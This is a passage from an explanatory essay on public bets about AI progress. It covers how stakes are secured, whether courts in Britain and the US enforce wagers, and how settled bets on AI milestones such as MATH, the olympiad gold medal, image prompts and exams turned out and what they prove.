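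Kaufman's *Long Term Bets* suggests matching the arrangement to how much the bettors trust each other. He usually just confirms a bet by email. When more money is at stake or there is less trust, he has used an investment account that both bettors pay into, though he warns that one of them could still cheat or disappear. A trusted friend could hold the stakes more cheaply than Long Bets does, but might die or go bankrupt before the bet ends.

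Colbourn prefers to hold cryptocurrency, so he also considered smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency and release it automatically. A bet on complete extinction is unusually easy to program because the contract can pay Grilo in January 2028 whatever happens. If everyone is dead, it doesn't matter where the money goes. But cryptocurrency prices can fall a long way, and to guarantee €20,000 after a 50% fall, Colbourn would have to lock up €40,000 worth. Both men would also have to trust that the program had no serious bugs.

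A claim on Colbourn's rental house looks more promising. He couldn't get a mortgage on it, so pledging it would use wealth he wasn't about to spend, and he could keep collecting the rent. One commenter was willing to bet up to $10,000 if a building or something similar secured the debt. But someone who had consulted a lawyer told Colbourn that such a contract would not be enforceable.

Colbourn thought trust was easier because the payments were donations. Grilo was used to donating several thousand dollars a year, so handing over the advance felt much like making a large donation. It also reassured him that Colbourn wanted the money for a cause and not for himself. If the repayment goes straight to a charity, Grilo avoids losing 10% of it to tax. But a winner can't spend the money, and Gosselin's readers show that people don't always pay charities either.

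Grilo's terms also require Colbourn's heirs to pay if Colbourn has died. If Grilo dies, the money goes to the last organization he named. These clauses are easy to include, but the heirs never signed the agreement and may not feel bound by it, especially if they thought the bet was foolish.

### Whether a court would help

In Great Britain, a winner can sue for a private wager much as they could for any other debt. Under the *Gambling Act 2005*, a contract's connection with gambling "shall not prevent its enforcement", a rule that applies to agreements made since September 1, 2007. The act also repealed older laws that voided security given for gambling winnings, so a claim on a house in England, such as Colbourn's, should no longer fail merely because the debt comes from a bet. The lawyer may have had other problems in mind, such as the rules on mortgages and lending.

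The official notes to the *Gambling Act 2005* explain that gambling contracts can still be void for the same reasons as other contracts, including illegality, mistake and lack of intention. Lack of intention could matter for a bet agreed in a few social media posts, because the loser might argue that neither side meant to create a legal obligation. The bettors can reduce this risk by signing a document that says they intend the bet to be legally binding.

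Under the old British law, the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace lost the money he had won in a bet on the shape of the Earth. In 1870 John Hampden, who believed the Earth was flat, bet £500 that nobody could show him a curved canal or lake. Wallace accepted, and both men deposited their stakes with John Walsh. The two referees disagreed about the result of an experiment on a straight canal in Cambridgeshire, so the bettors left the decision to Walsh, who ruled for Wallace. Hampden demanded his £500 back, but Walsh paid it to Wallace anyway.

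In *Hampden v. Walsh* (1876), the Queen's Bench Division held that the wager was void and that Hampden was entitled to his deposit because he had asked for it before Walsh paid it out. Walsh's lawyers argued that the agreement was a way of testing a scientific question, not a wager. The judges disagreed, partly because the written agreement described it as a wager, and concluded that Hampden's aim was "to back his own opinion". That description would fit most of the bets on AI. According to the Law Gazette, Hampden also won £200 in costs, and Wallace paid the bill. Wallace had earlier won £600 from Hampden for libel, but Hampden had pleaded bankruptcy.

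The New York State Senate's *Illegal wagers, bets and stakes* (2014) makes it unlawful to bet on any "unknown or contingent event", which would cover AGI, explosive growth and the end of the world. Another section, *Contracts on account of money or property wagered, bet or staked* (2014), voids contracts for such bets. A third, *Property staked may be recovered* (2014), lets bettors sue the winner or the stakeholder for their stakes, even after losing and after the stakeholder has paid. Hampden had to object before Walsh handed over the money, but in New York he could have waited until afterwards, so escrow there protects a winner much less than it seems to.

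California's courts won't help a winner collect either. In *Tak Chun Gaming Promotion Company Limited v. Long* (2023), a California resident had borrowed more than $11 million in casino tokens in Macau, where gambling is legal, and repaid about $1.7 million. The California Court of Appeal refused to help the lender collect the rest. It reasoned that keeping gambling debts out of court discourages people from running up ruinous debts, whether or not the gambling was lawful. The loans remained valid, so the lender could still sue elsewhere. Nevada's courts followed a similar rule until the state legislature changed it. In *Caught in the Intersection Between Public Policy and Practicality*, the legal scholar Joseph Kelly traces American reluctance to enforce gambling debts to an English statute of 1710 and to Roman law.

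Calling a bet a loan therefore does not reliably make it enforceable. The Macau agreements were loans, but the lender knew the money was for gambling. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Gaming Contracts and Futures* voids promises to repay money lent for betting. A prepaid bet differs slightly because the advance may go to a campaign group and the repayment depends on an uncertain event, but a New York court could still treat it as a wager.

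For a bet on complete extinction, the two sides could avoid this problem by leaving the condition out. Colbourn could promise to pay €20,000 in January 2028 regardless of what happened, since nobody would collect if everyone were dead. The agreement would then be an ordinary loan in both form and effect. It might still break laws on interest rates or lending, and publicly calling it a bet would not help in court. This wouldn't work for bruce's agreement, under which Colbourn owes nothing if 900 million people survive, or for a bet on economic growth.

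Colbourn and bruce instead used a deed in which Colbourn promises a gift if the condition is met. bruce published a template but warned that it was not guaranteed to be enforceable. A judge might treat the donation and the promised gift together as a wager.

Sending the winnings to charity doesn't clearly change the legal position. The three New York sections make no exception for charitable stakes. The judges in *Hampden v. Walsh* described a wager as an agreement in which the winner takes both stakes, so bettors could argue that they aren't wagering if neither can keep the money. Long Bets avoids default by collecting both donations at the start, whereas Gosselin's readers had only promised to donate later.

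Even an enforceable debt may not be worth pursuing. Annan was working in Japan when he made his bet with two people in Russia, and suing them there could easily have cost more than $10,000.

### A verdict without the money

Annan told Waldman that he had already proved his point. The bet's dates and terms and the temperature records were all public, so anyone could check that he had won. Mashnich and Bashkirtsev's forecast was wrong whether or not they paid, but their failure to pay made the bet less useful as evidence of what they had believed in 2005, since they may never have expected to risk $10,000.

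Payment may not settle the argument either. After Simmons's colleagues awarded the $5,000, one of his friends maintained that Simmons had still been right to expect oil to become more expensive. Adjusted for inflation, the price had risen slightly, from about $65 to $71, but Simmons had predicted that it would more than triple.

A public record shows who won a bet only if both sides agreed to the terms. In 2007 the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong challenged Al Gore to a bet on global temperatures, and he kept score for years although Gore never accepted. Armstrong assigned Gore a forecast of 0.3°C of warming per decade, which he attributed to the UN's climate panel, but according to Gavin the panel's forecasts were much closer to 0.2°C. So Armstrong could have declared himself the winner by beating a forecast Gore never made.

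Wallace and Hampden agreed on their terms and on Walsh as the final judge. When the court ordered Walsh to return Hampden's £500, it did not question his finding that the canal curved by about five feet over six miles.

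## What the settled AI bets have shown

Most public bets on AI are still open, but several have ended, some of them years early because one side conceded. Most of the winners had expected faster progress. How much this proves depends on how well the milestones measured what the bettors disagreed about.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu responded to a post that gave a more than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. They offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by a deadline. A LessWrong user called Tomás B. bet $500 against them at even odds, with a deadline of January 1, 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger also bet against them, with a deadline of January 1, 2030, and risked $1,500 to win $500. At those odds, he would break even on average if AI had a 75% chance of reaching at least two milestones.

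Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, and Besiroglu on December 23 of that year. The table gives Barnett's view of each milestone in hindsight, taken from a comment under the pair's offer, and a rough assessment of its current status.

| Milestone | Barnett in hindsight | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | The trend pointed above 90% within a few years | Averages passed 80% by 2023; every subject is harder to confirm |
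| A training run worth $1 billion at cloud prices, or of more than 10^30 operations | Likely if computing power kept doubling every six months | Probably met; depends on cost estimates |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed little insight | Met in 2024 |
| Over 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | The test accepted some incorrect programs | Probably within reach |
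| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Perhaps easier than he had believed | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably does the dishes at close to human speed | Still thought he was right | Unconfirmed |
| A Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not very far, since most people drive more in a lifetime | Unconfirmed; needs figures from Tesla |

AI passed 90% on MATH and reached the gold-medal standard before 2026, so the two men would have lost both bets at the first deadline even if nothing else on the list counted.

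Barnett began to doubt the bet within months. In June 2022 Google's Minerva model scored above 50% on MATH. He downloaded the problems and found that many needed only routine calculation. Until then he had relied on the test makers' description and on examples other people had picked. The earlier record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and was low mostly because nobody had tried a large one. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he said that his timelines had been too long and that he had not noticed AI would reach the milestones in time unless progress slowed down a lot.

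He was surprised that so few people had taken the bet, but the mistake was easy to make. One reader who worked with robots predicted that AI would still be unable to reach six of the seven milestones in 2030.

When Barnett conceded, nobody had confirmed that AI had reached any of the milestones. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two days earlier, averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. Other people were already claiming victory on his opponents' behalf. One cited a British government plan for a £900 million supercomputer, and Barnett replied that the money had to be spent on a single training run to count. He did not look forward to years of such disputes, and thought that if he did win, it would probably be on a technicality.

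One of the winners accepted the money but sensibly reserved the right to return it if the concession turned out to be wrong. Conceding early was simpler than using the settlement contract Besiroglu had invented for long bets, but in 2023 it showed onlookers only that two forecasters had changed their forecasts. The evidence that they had been right to concede came in 2024 and 2025.

### Benchmarks and the end of the world

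Some readers thought the bet did not contradict the claim it answered. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance within seven years would take the 2026 bet only if they gave the milestones more than a 50% chance, and the 2030 bet only if they gave them more than 75%. A reader who roughly agreed with the 30% claim said they wouldn't take either. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet, so they could offer it while expecting AI to reach several milestones by then. Barnett did expect this, and wrote when he made the bet that he would probably lose it.

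Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. This is right, but it doesn't follow that the chance should be 75%. He also argued that doing well on benchmarks was very far from transforming the economy, so he could expect high benchmark scores soon without expecting economic transformation soon.

If Barnett was right about that gap, the bet could give strong evidence against imminent AGI but only weak evidence for it. Suppose two milestones had a 90% chance of being reached by 2026 if dangerous AI was close, and a 50% chance if it wasn't. Someone who initially put the chance that it was close at 30% should have lowered it to 8% if Barnett had won, but raised it only to 44% when he lost.

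After Barnett conceded, one reader argued that he should now accept the claim he had bet against and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed. He had moved his median date for AI that scored very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that would "radically transform the human condition" from about 2070 to 2047. But he still thought regulation, war and other obstacles could delay the effects of impressive software.

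### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the olympiad

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, also bet, without money, on the gold medal that helped to decide Barnett's bet. They disagreed about how abruptly AI would become powerful, and in late 2021 they looked for a nearer-term question on which their forecasts differed. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) treats as exactly 16%.

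The stake was credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. One bit of evidence doubles the odds in favor of one forecaster over another. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get log₂(16/8), or one bit. If it didn't, Christiano would get log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano first suggested that people who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight if he won, then withdrew the suggestion because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

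Christiano also wrote down in advance how far a gold medal would change his mind. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. A silver or bronze would change neither. Because he thought gold so unlikely, its absence should have lowered the 25% only to about 24%. The result is much easier to interpret because he said beforehand what a loss would mean to him, which few bettors do.

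In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. One of the bettors, apparently Christiano, had promised in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to accept a credible public announcement about an AI built before July 15, 2025. The market settled in Yudkowsky's favor, with Christiano's confirmation.

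Daniel Paleka, a former olympiad silver medalist, was among the critics who had warned that a gold medal might mean less than it seemed to. He pointed out that a program could solve most geometry problems with brute-force algebra, so in a year with convenient problems it might win gold without much general ability. AI did not win gold that way; OpenAI said that it had used general-purpose techniques and had not built its model for the olympiad. The result is therefore better evidence about AI in general than Paleka had reason to expect.

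Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes a different objection, that the medal revealed little about recent progress because the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. This is compatible with Christiano's planned change of mind, since Epoch AI was comparing the models with those of a few months earlier, whereas Christiano had made his forecast more than three years before, when such a result seemed unlikely to him.

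Christiano was more confident that AI would fail to solve the hardest problem, giving it only a 4% chance of success. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that every model failed the sixth problem in 2025. Christiano evidently understood that some olympiad problems would remain very hard for machines, but underestimated how soon AI could solve the rest.

The medal did little to settle the argument about takeoff. Christiano had called the forecast mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky had also looked for events that only Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found none that would be decided "before the end of days". Yudkowsky suggested the world economy doubling within four years while the world still existed, which he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was willing to bet on something similar, but noted that Yudkowsky could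 hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

### Litt's concession in 2026

A reader of *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* objected that proving a major theorem takes quite different abilities from winning an olympiad. Litt made a similar point in a comment that Willison (2025) reproduces, noting that contestants average an hour and a half per problem while good research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles to AI doing such research on its own.

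In March 2025, Litt had already bet Besiroglu that AI would not be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in the field, by March 2030. Under the terms given in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu 2025), the AI must work without detailed mathematical guidance, on a computing budget of $100,000 per paper, and Litt decides whether the papers are good enough. Litt gave odds of 3:1, so Besiroglu would break even on average with a 25% chance of winning.

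Litt wrote in early 2026 that he now expected to lose, in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in August 2026, three and a half years before the deadline. His verdict is unusually convincing because he was judging his own bet, and could have kept ruling until 2030 that the papers fell slightly short of *Annals* quality without anyone being able to overrule him.

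This milestone is much closer to what the bettors disagreed about than an olympiad medal is, but it doesn't cover everything Litt means by mathematics. In *The Mathematician's Guide to AI* (Li and Litt, 2026), an interview posted the month after he conceded, he called some AI results impressive but argued that solving problems is only one part of the subject. He thought models still struggled with intuition, building theories and finding the right questions.

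### Scott Alexander's pictures

In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when a prompt asked for lipstick on the fox, it tended to put it on the astronaut. Alexander expected such mistakes to disappear after "a few months of future research". Vitor, a commenter on his blog, thought the mistakes came from a lack of real understanding and that fixing them might be as hard as building human-level AI.

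They bet $100 each on five prompts. One asked for a library scene in the style of stained glass, in which a raven holding a key perches on a woman's shoulder. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. Gwern would settle any dispute.

After three months, Alexander announced that he had won. Readers protested, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling company Surge, asked his staff to grade the images. They accepted the cat in a top hat but rejected the llama and the robot farmer. The object on the llama's tail looked more like a globe than a bell, and the farmer's basketball, which was supposed to be red, was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes what happened next.

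| Date | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander, 4 according to a LessWrong user |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 according to Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

Even a list of objects in a picture leaves room for judgment. The LessWrong user was a more generous judge than Alexander, even though Alexander stood to gain from a high score (*Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*). Gwern accepted the last basketball as red only after allowing for the image's overall yellow tint.

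Allowing ten attempts per prompt made the test easier than it looks. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have a 65% chance of passing any one prompt, and a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five. ChatGPT 4o got all five right on the first attempt, so it didn't need the extra attempts. Alexander came to think the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had been getting some scenes right by coincidence.

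Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast of a few months was too short. By Surge's grading, AI had still not met the standard after a year and a half. Vitor's forecast was further off, unless the image generators of 2025 count as human-level AI.

Alexander draws the broader conclusion that understanding is just matching deeper patterns. The bet is weaker evidence for this, because a skeptic could accept the result and say that the newer models understand what the older ones didn't. Alexander also found that ChatGPT 4o failed on a more crowded scene, in which a fox wearing lipstick held a basketball and a newspaper while a raven with a key sat on its shoulder. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, someone who appears to be Gary Marcus denied that the bet had refuted him, saying that his main claim in 2022 had been about the limits of scaling up training data. Three years of progress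 in image generation could have come from scale or from new methods, and the results on the five prompts don't show which.

### Caplan's midterms

Caplan's exam bet with Barnett is still officially open. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan wrote that new technologies overpromise and underdeliver at least 95% of the time, and compared enthusiasm for AI to mass hysteria. By January 30, 2029, he must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. Caplan grades the answers as he would a student's. If Barnett thinks an exam or a grade is unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who can replace the exam with an earlier one. The stakes are $500 each, and Barnett paid his in January 2023.

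ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100 on the midterm that prompted the bet. Two months after the terms were agreed, GPT-4 scored 73, the equivalent of the fourth-best student in the class. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett reports running and grading the test separately and giving GPT-4 only 66. The two sets of answers differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but Caplan does not seem to have graded harshly to protect his bet.

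Caplan first suspected that GPT-4's training data included his blog post with the suggested answers, so he tested the model on an exam for a course he had never taught before. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90, higher than any of his students. Caplan compared himself to doubting Thomas, who believed after touching Jesus's wounds.

"Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. But he did not concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. If the AI had a 90% chance of an A on each exam, it would fall short of five A's 11% of the time, so his estimate would be about right. But Barnett can choose a much better model than GPT-4, and traders on Manifold gave Caplan only a 7% chance in early 2025. Caplan also had less reason than Barnett to end a losing bet early, because he was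 already holding Barnett's $500 and, as he remarked, inflation was reducing the real value of what he might have to repay.

GPT-4's grades changed Caplan's opinion of the software more than his opinion of its importance. When he later bet Karnofsky on world output, he still expected AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Barnett had drawn a similar distinction between benchmarks and the economy in 2022. Caplan's position is reasonable, since a reader of the original bet had pointed out that exam success has little to do with the skills people use at work. But Caplan had chosen the exams himself, and had treated ChatGPT's D as a reason to doubt the enthusiasts.

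A bettor can also nearly lose a bet despite being right about the underlying thesis. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large member would leave the European Union by 2020, against someone who thought the EU was about to fall apart. Britain left 30 days after the deadline. A reader of Bet On It observed that if Britain had left a month earlier, Caplan would have lost to someone who was wrong about the EU collapsing.

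### Forecasts of fast progress that failed

Settled bets lost by people who expected fast progress are much harder to find, even though some of their forecasts were wrong. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Taylor judged the forecast false and records no one taking the bet. Before the end of 2025, Taelin was predicting that AGI would more likely than not arrive in 2026.

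Other failed predictions in Taylor's collection include a forecast of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025, and a claim that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six months of improvement. Most of the forecasts about 2025 that Taylor checked overestimated AI. Taylor warned that this sample is biased too, because people who make striking predictions about the next year or two usually expect AI to be impressive.

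These failures don't contradict the bets. The winners had bet on specific tests, such as an olympiad or a set of five prompts, while Taelin and the others were predicting AGI, mass unemployment or the solution of a particular famous problem within about a year. Someone could consistently have bet on fast progress in the first group and against it in the second, and would have done very well. Skeptics could have won money in 2024 by accepting offers from people like Taelin.

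The person predicting an upheaval has also all but lost the AI crash bet, although in this case Remmelt predicted that the industry would shrink. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, both men expected slower progress than in the most dramatic scenarios, and Abramovitch gave Remmelt about a 4% chance of winning. Remmelt wrote under the LessWrong version of the post that he still thought a crash fairly likely, and that most customers might keep paying for subscriptions even if investment slumped.

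### Changed minds

Most of the losers changed their forecasts in response to the evidence, usually before they had formally lost. Barnett shortened his timelines after looking at the MATH problems, and Litt said that he had changed his mind slowly over the year before he conceded. Having money and a reputation at stake probably made them pay closer attention. Barnett might never have downloaded the problems without the bet.

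People without a bet changed their minds as well. François Chollet, an AI researcher known for deflating optimistic predictions, had recently shortened his timelines, according to *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025). Opinion can also change more than once within a year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin describes preparing an explanation of why people's timelines were getting longer, which he called perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. Opinion reversed as he was finishing his research.

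Losing is less likely to change a bettor's mind when the milestone was a poor proxy for their thesis, because they can concede the milestone and keep the thesis. Caplan's own betting oath forbids a loser to claim to have been "really right", but a reader of Bet On It was disappointed that Caplan had said something similar about his climate bet. Such a claim may sometimes be correct, as Caplan's would have been had he lost his bet about the EU. Christiano's method is a good safeguard, because a bettor who has published in advance how much a loss would change their probability can't easily decide afterward that the loss means nothing.

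There is little evidence that the winners gained influence. Alexander and Yudkowsky already had large audiences, and the effect of a bet is hard to separate from everything else that drew attention to AI between 2022 and 2026. Tomás B. and Helm-Burger won money and congratulations from Barnett, and one of the two promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research. The losers don't seem to have suffered much either. Barnett had worried that losing would destroy his credibility, but a reader told him that making the bet was virtuous and that very few people had been willing to take the other side.

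### How much the results prove

The table lists the completed bets for money on AI capabilities. For each bet, it gives the chance of winning that the side expecting faster progress needed to break even.

| Winner and loser | Winner's break-even probability | Deadline | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomás B. against Barnett and Besiroglu | 50% | January 2026 | 2023, by concession |
| Helm-Burger against Barnett and Besiroglu | 75% | January 2030 | 2023, by concession |
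| Alexander against Vitor | 50% | June 2025 | June 2025 |
| Besiroglu against Litt | 25% | March 2030 | August 2026, by concession |

The side that expected faster progress won all four. But Helm-Burger was bound to win if Tomás B. did, because two milestones reached by 2026 would also have been reached by 2030. That leaves three separate results. If the odds had been fair and the results independent, the side that expected faster progress would have had a 1 in 16 chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25) of winning all three. The real probability is higher, because all three depended on the same progress in neural networks.

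The timing of the results also favors the side expecting fast progress. Someone who bets that AI will do something by 2030 can win in any year before then, but their opponent has to wait until 2030. Suppose people made 100 such bets at the start of 2023, and the side expecting fast progress was going to win exactly half of them, at a steady rate over the seven years. By the end of 2026 that side would have won about 29 bets and lost none, so its record on settled bets would be perfect even though it would eventually lose half of the 100.

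The remedy is to count only bets whose deadlines have passed, whoever won. That leaves wins by Tomás B. and Alexander and an unpaid one by Yudkowsky, and the gold medal counted toward both Tomás B.'s result and Yudkowsky's. These are too few to rank anyone's judgment. Bettors also choose their opponents, and Barnett and Besiroglu chose milestones they later saw were weak, so Tomás B.'s win reflects their list as much as his foresight.

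The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament avoids some of these problems, because its organizers chose the questions and every participant had to answer them. Its early results on AI agree with those of the bets, since experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress on benchmarks than occurred. Together, the tournament and the bets are fairly good evidence that most people who made careful forecasts between 2021 and 2025 underestimated how quickly AI would pass well-defined tests. They don't show that those who expected faster progress are also right about the economy or extinction, on which no comparable bet has yet been settled.

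Barnett's views would now be hard to assign to one camp. In a 2025 forecast that Taylor collected, he did not expect US growth to pass 15% in any year up to 2029, but he has bet both Sanders and Caplan that growth will become explosive by 2043. Besiroglu lost in 2023 to people who expected faster progress, then beat Litt by expecting faster progress than Litt did. A tally of wins and losses by camp would have to count both Barnett and Besiroglu on both sides.
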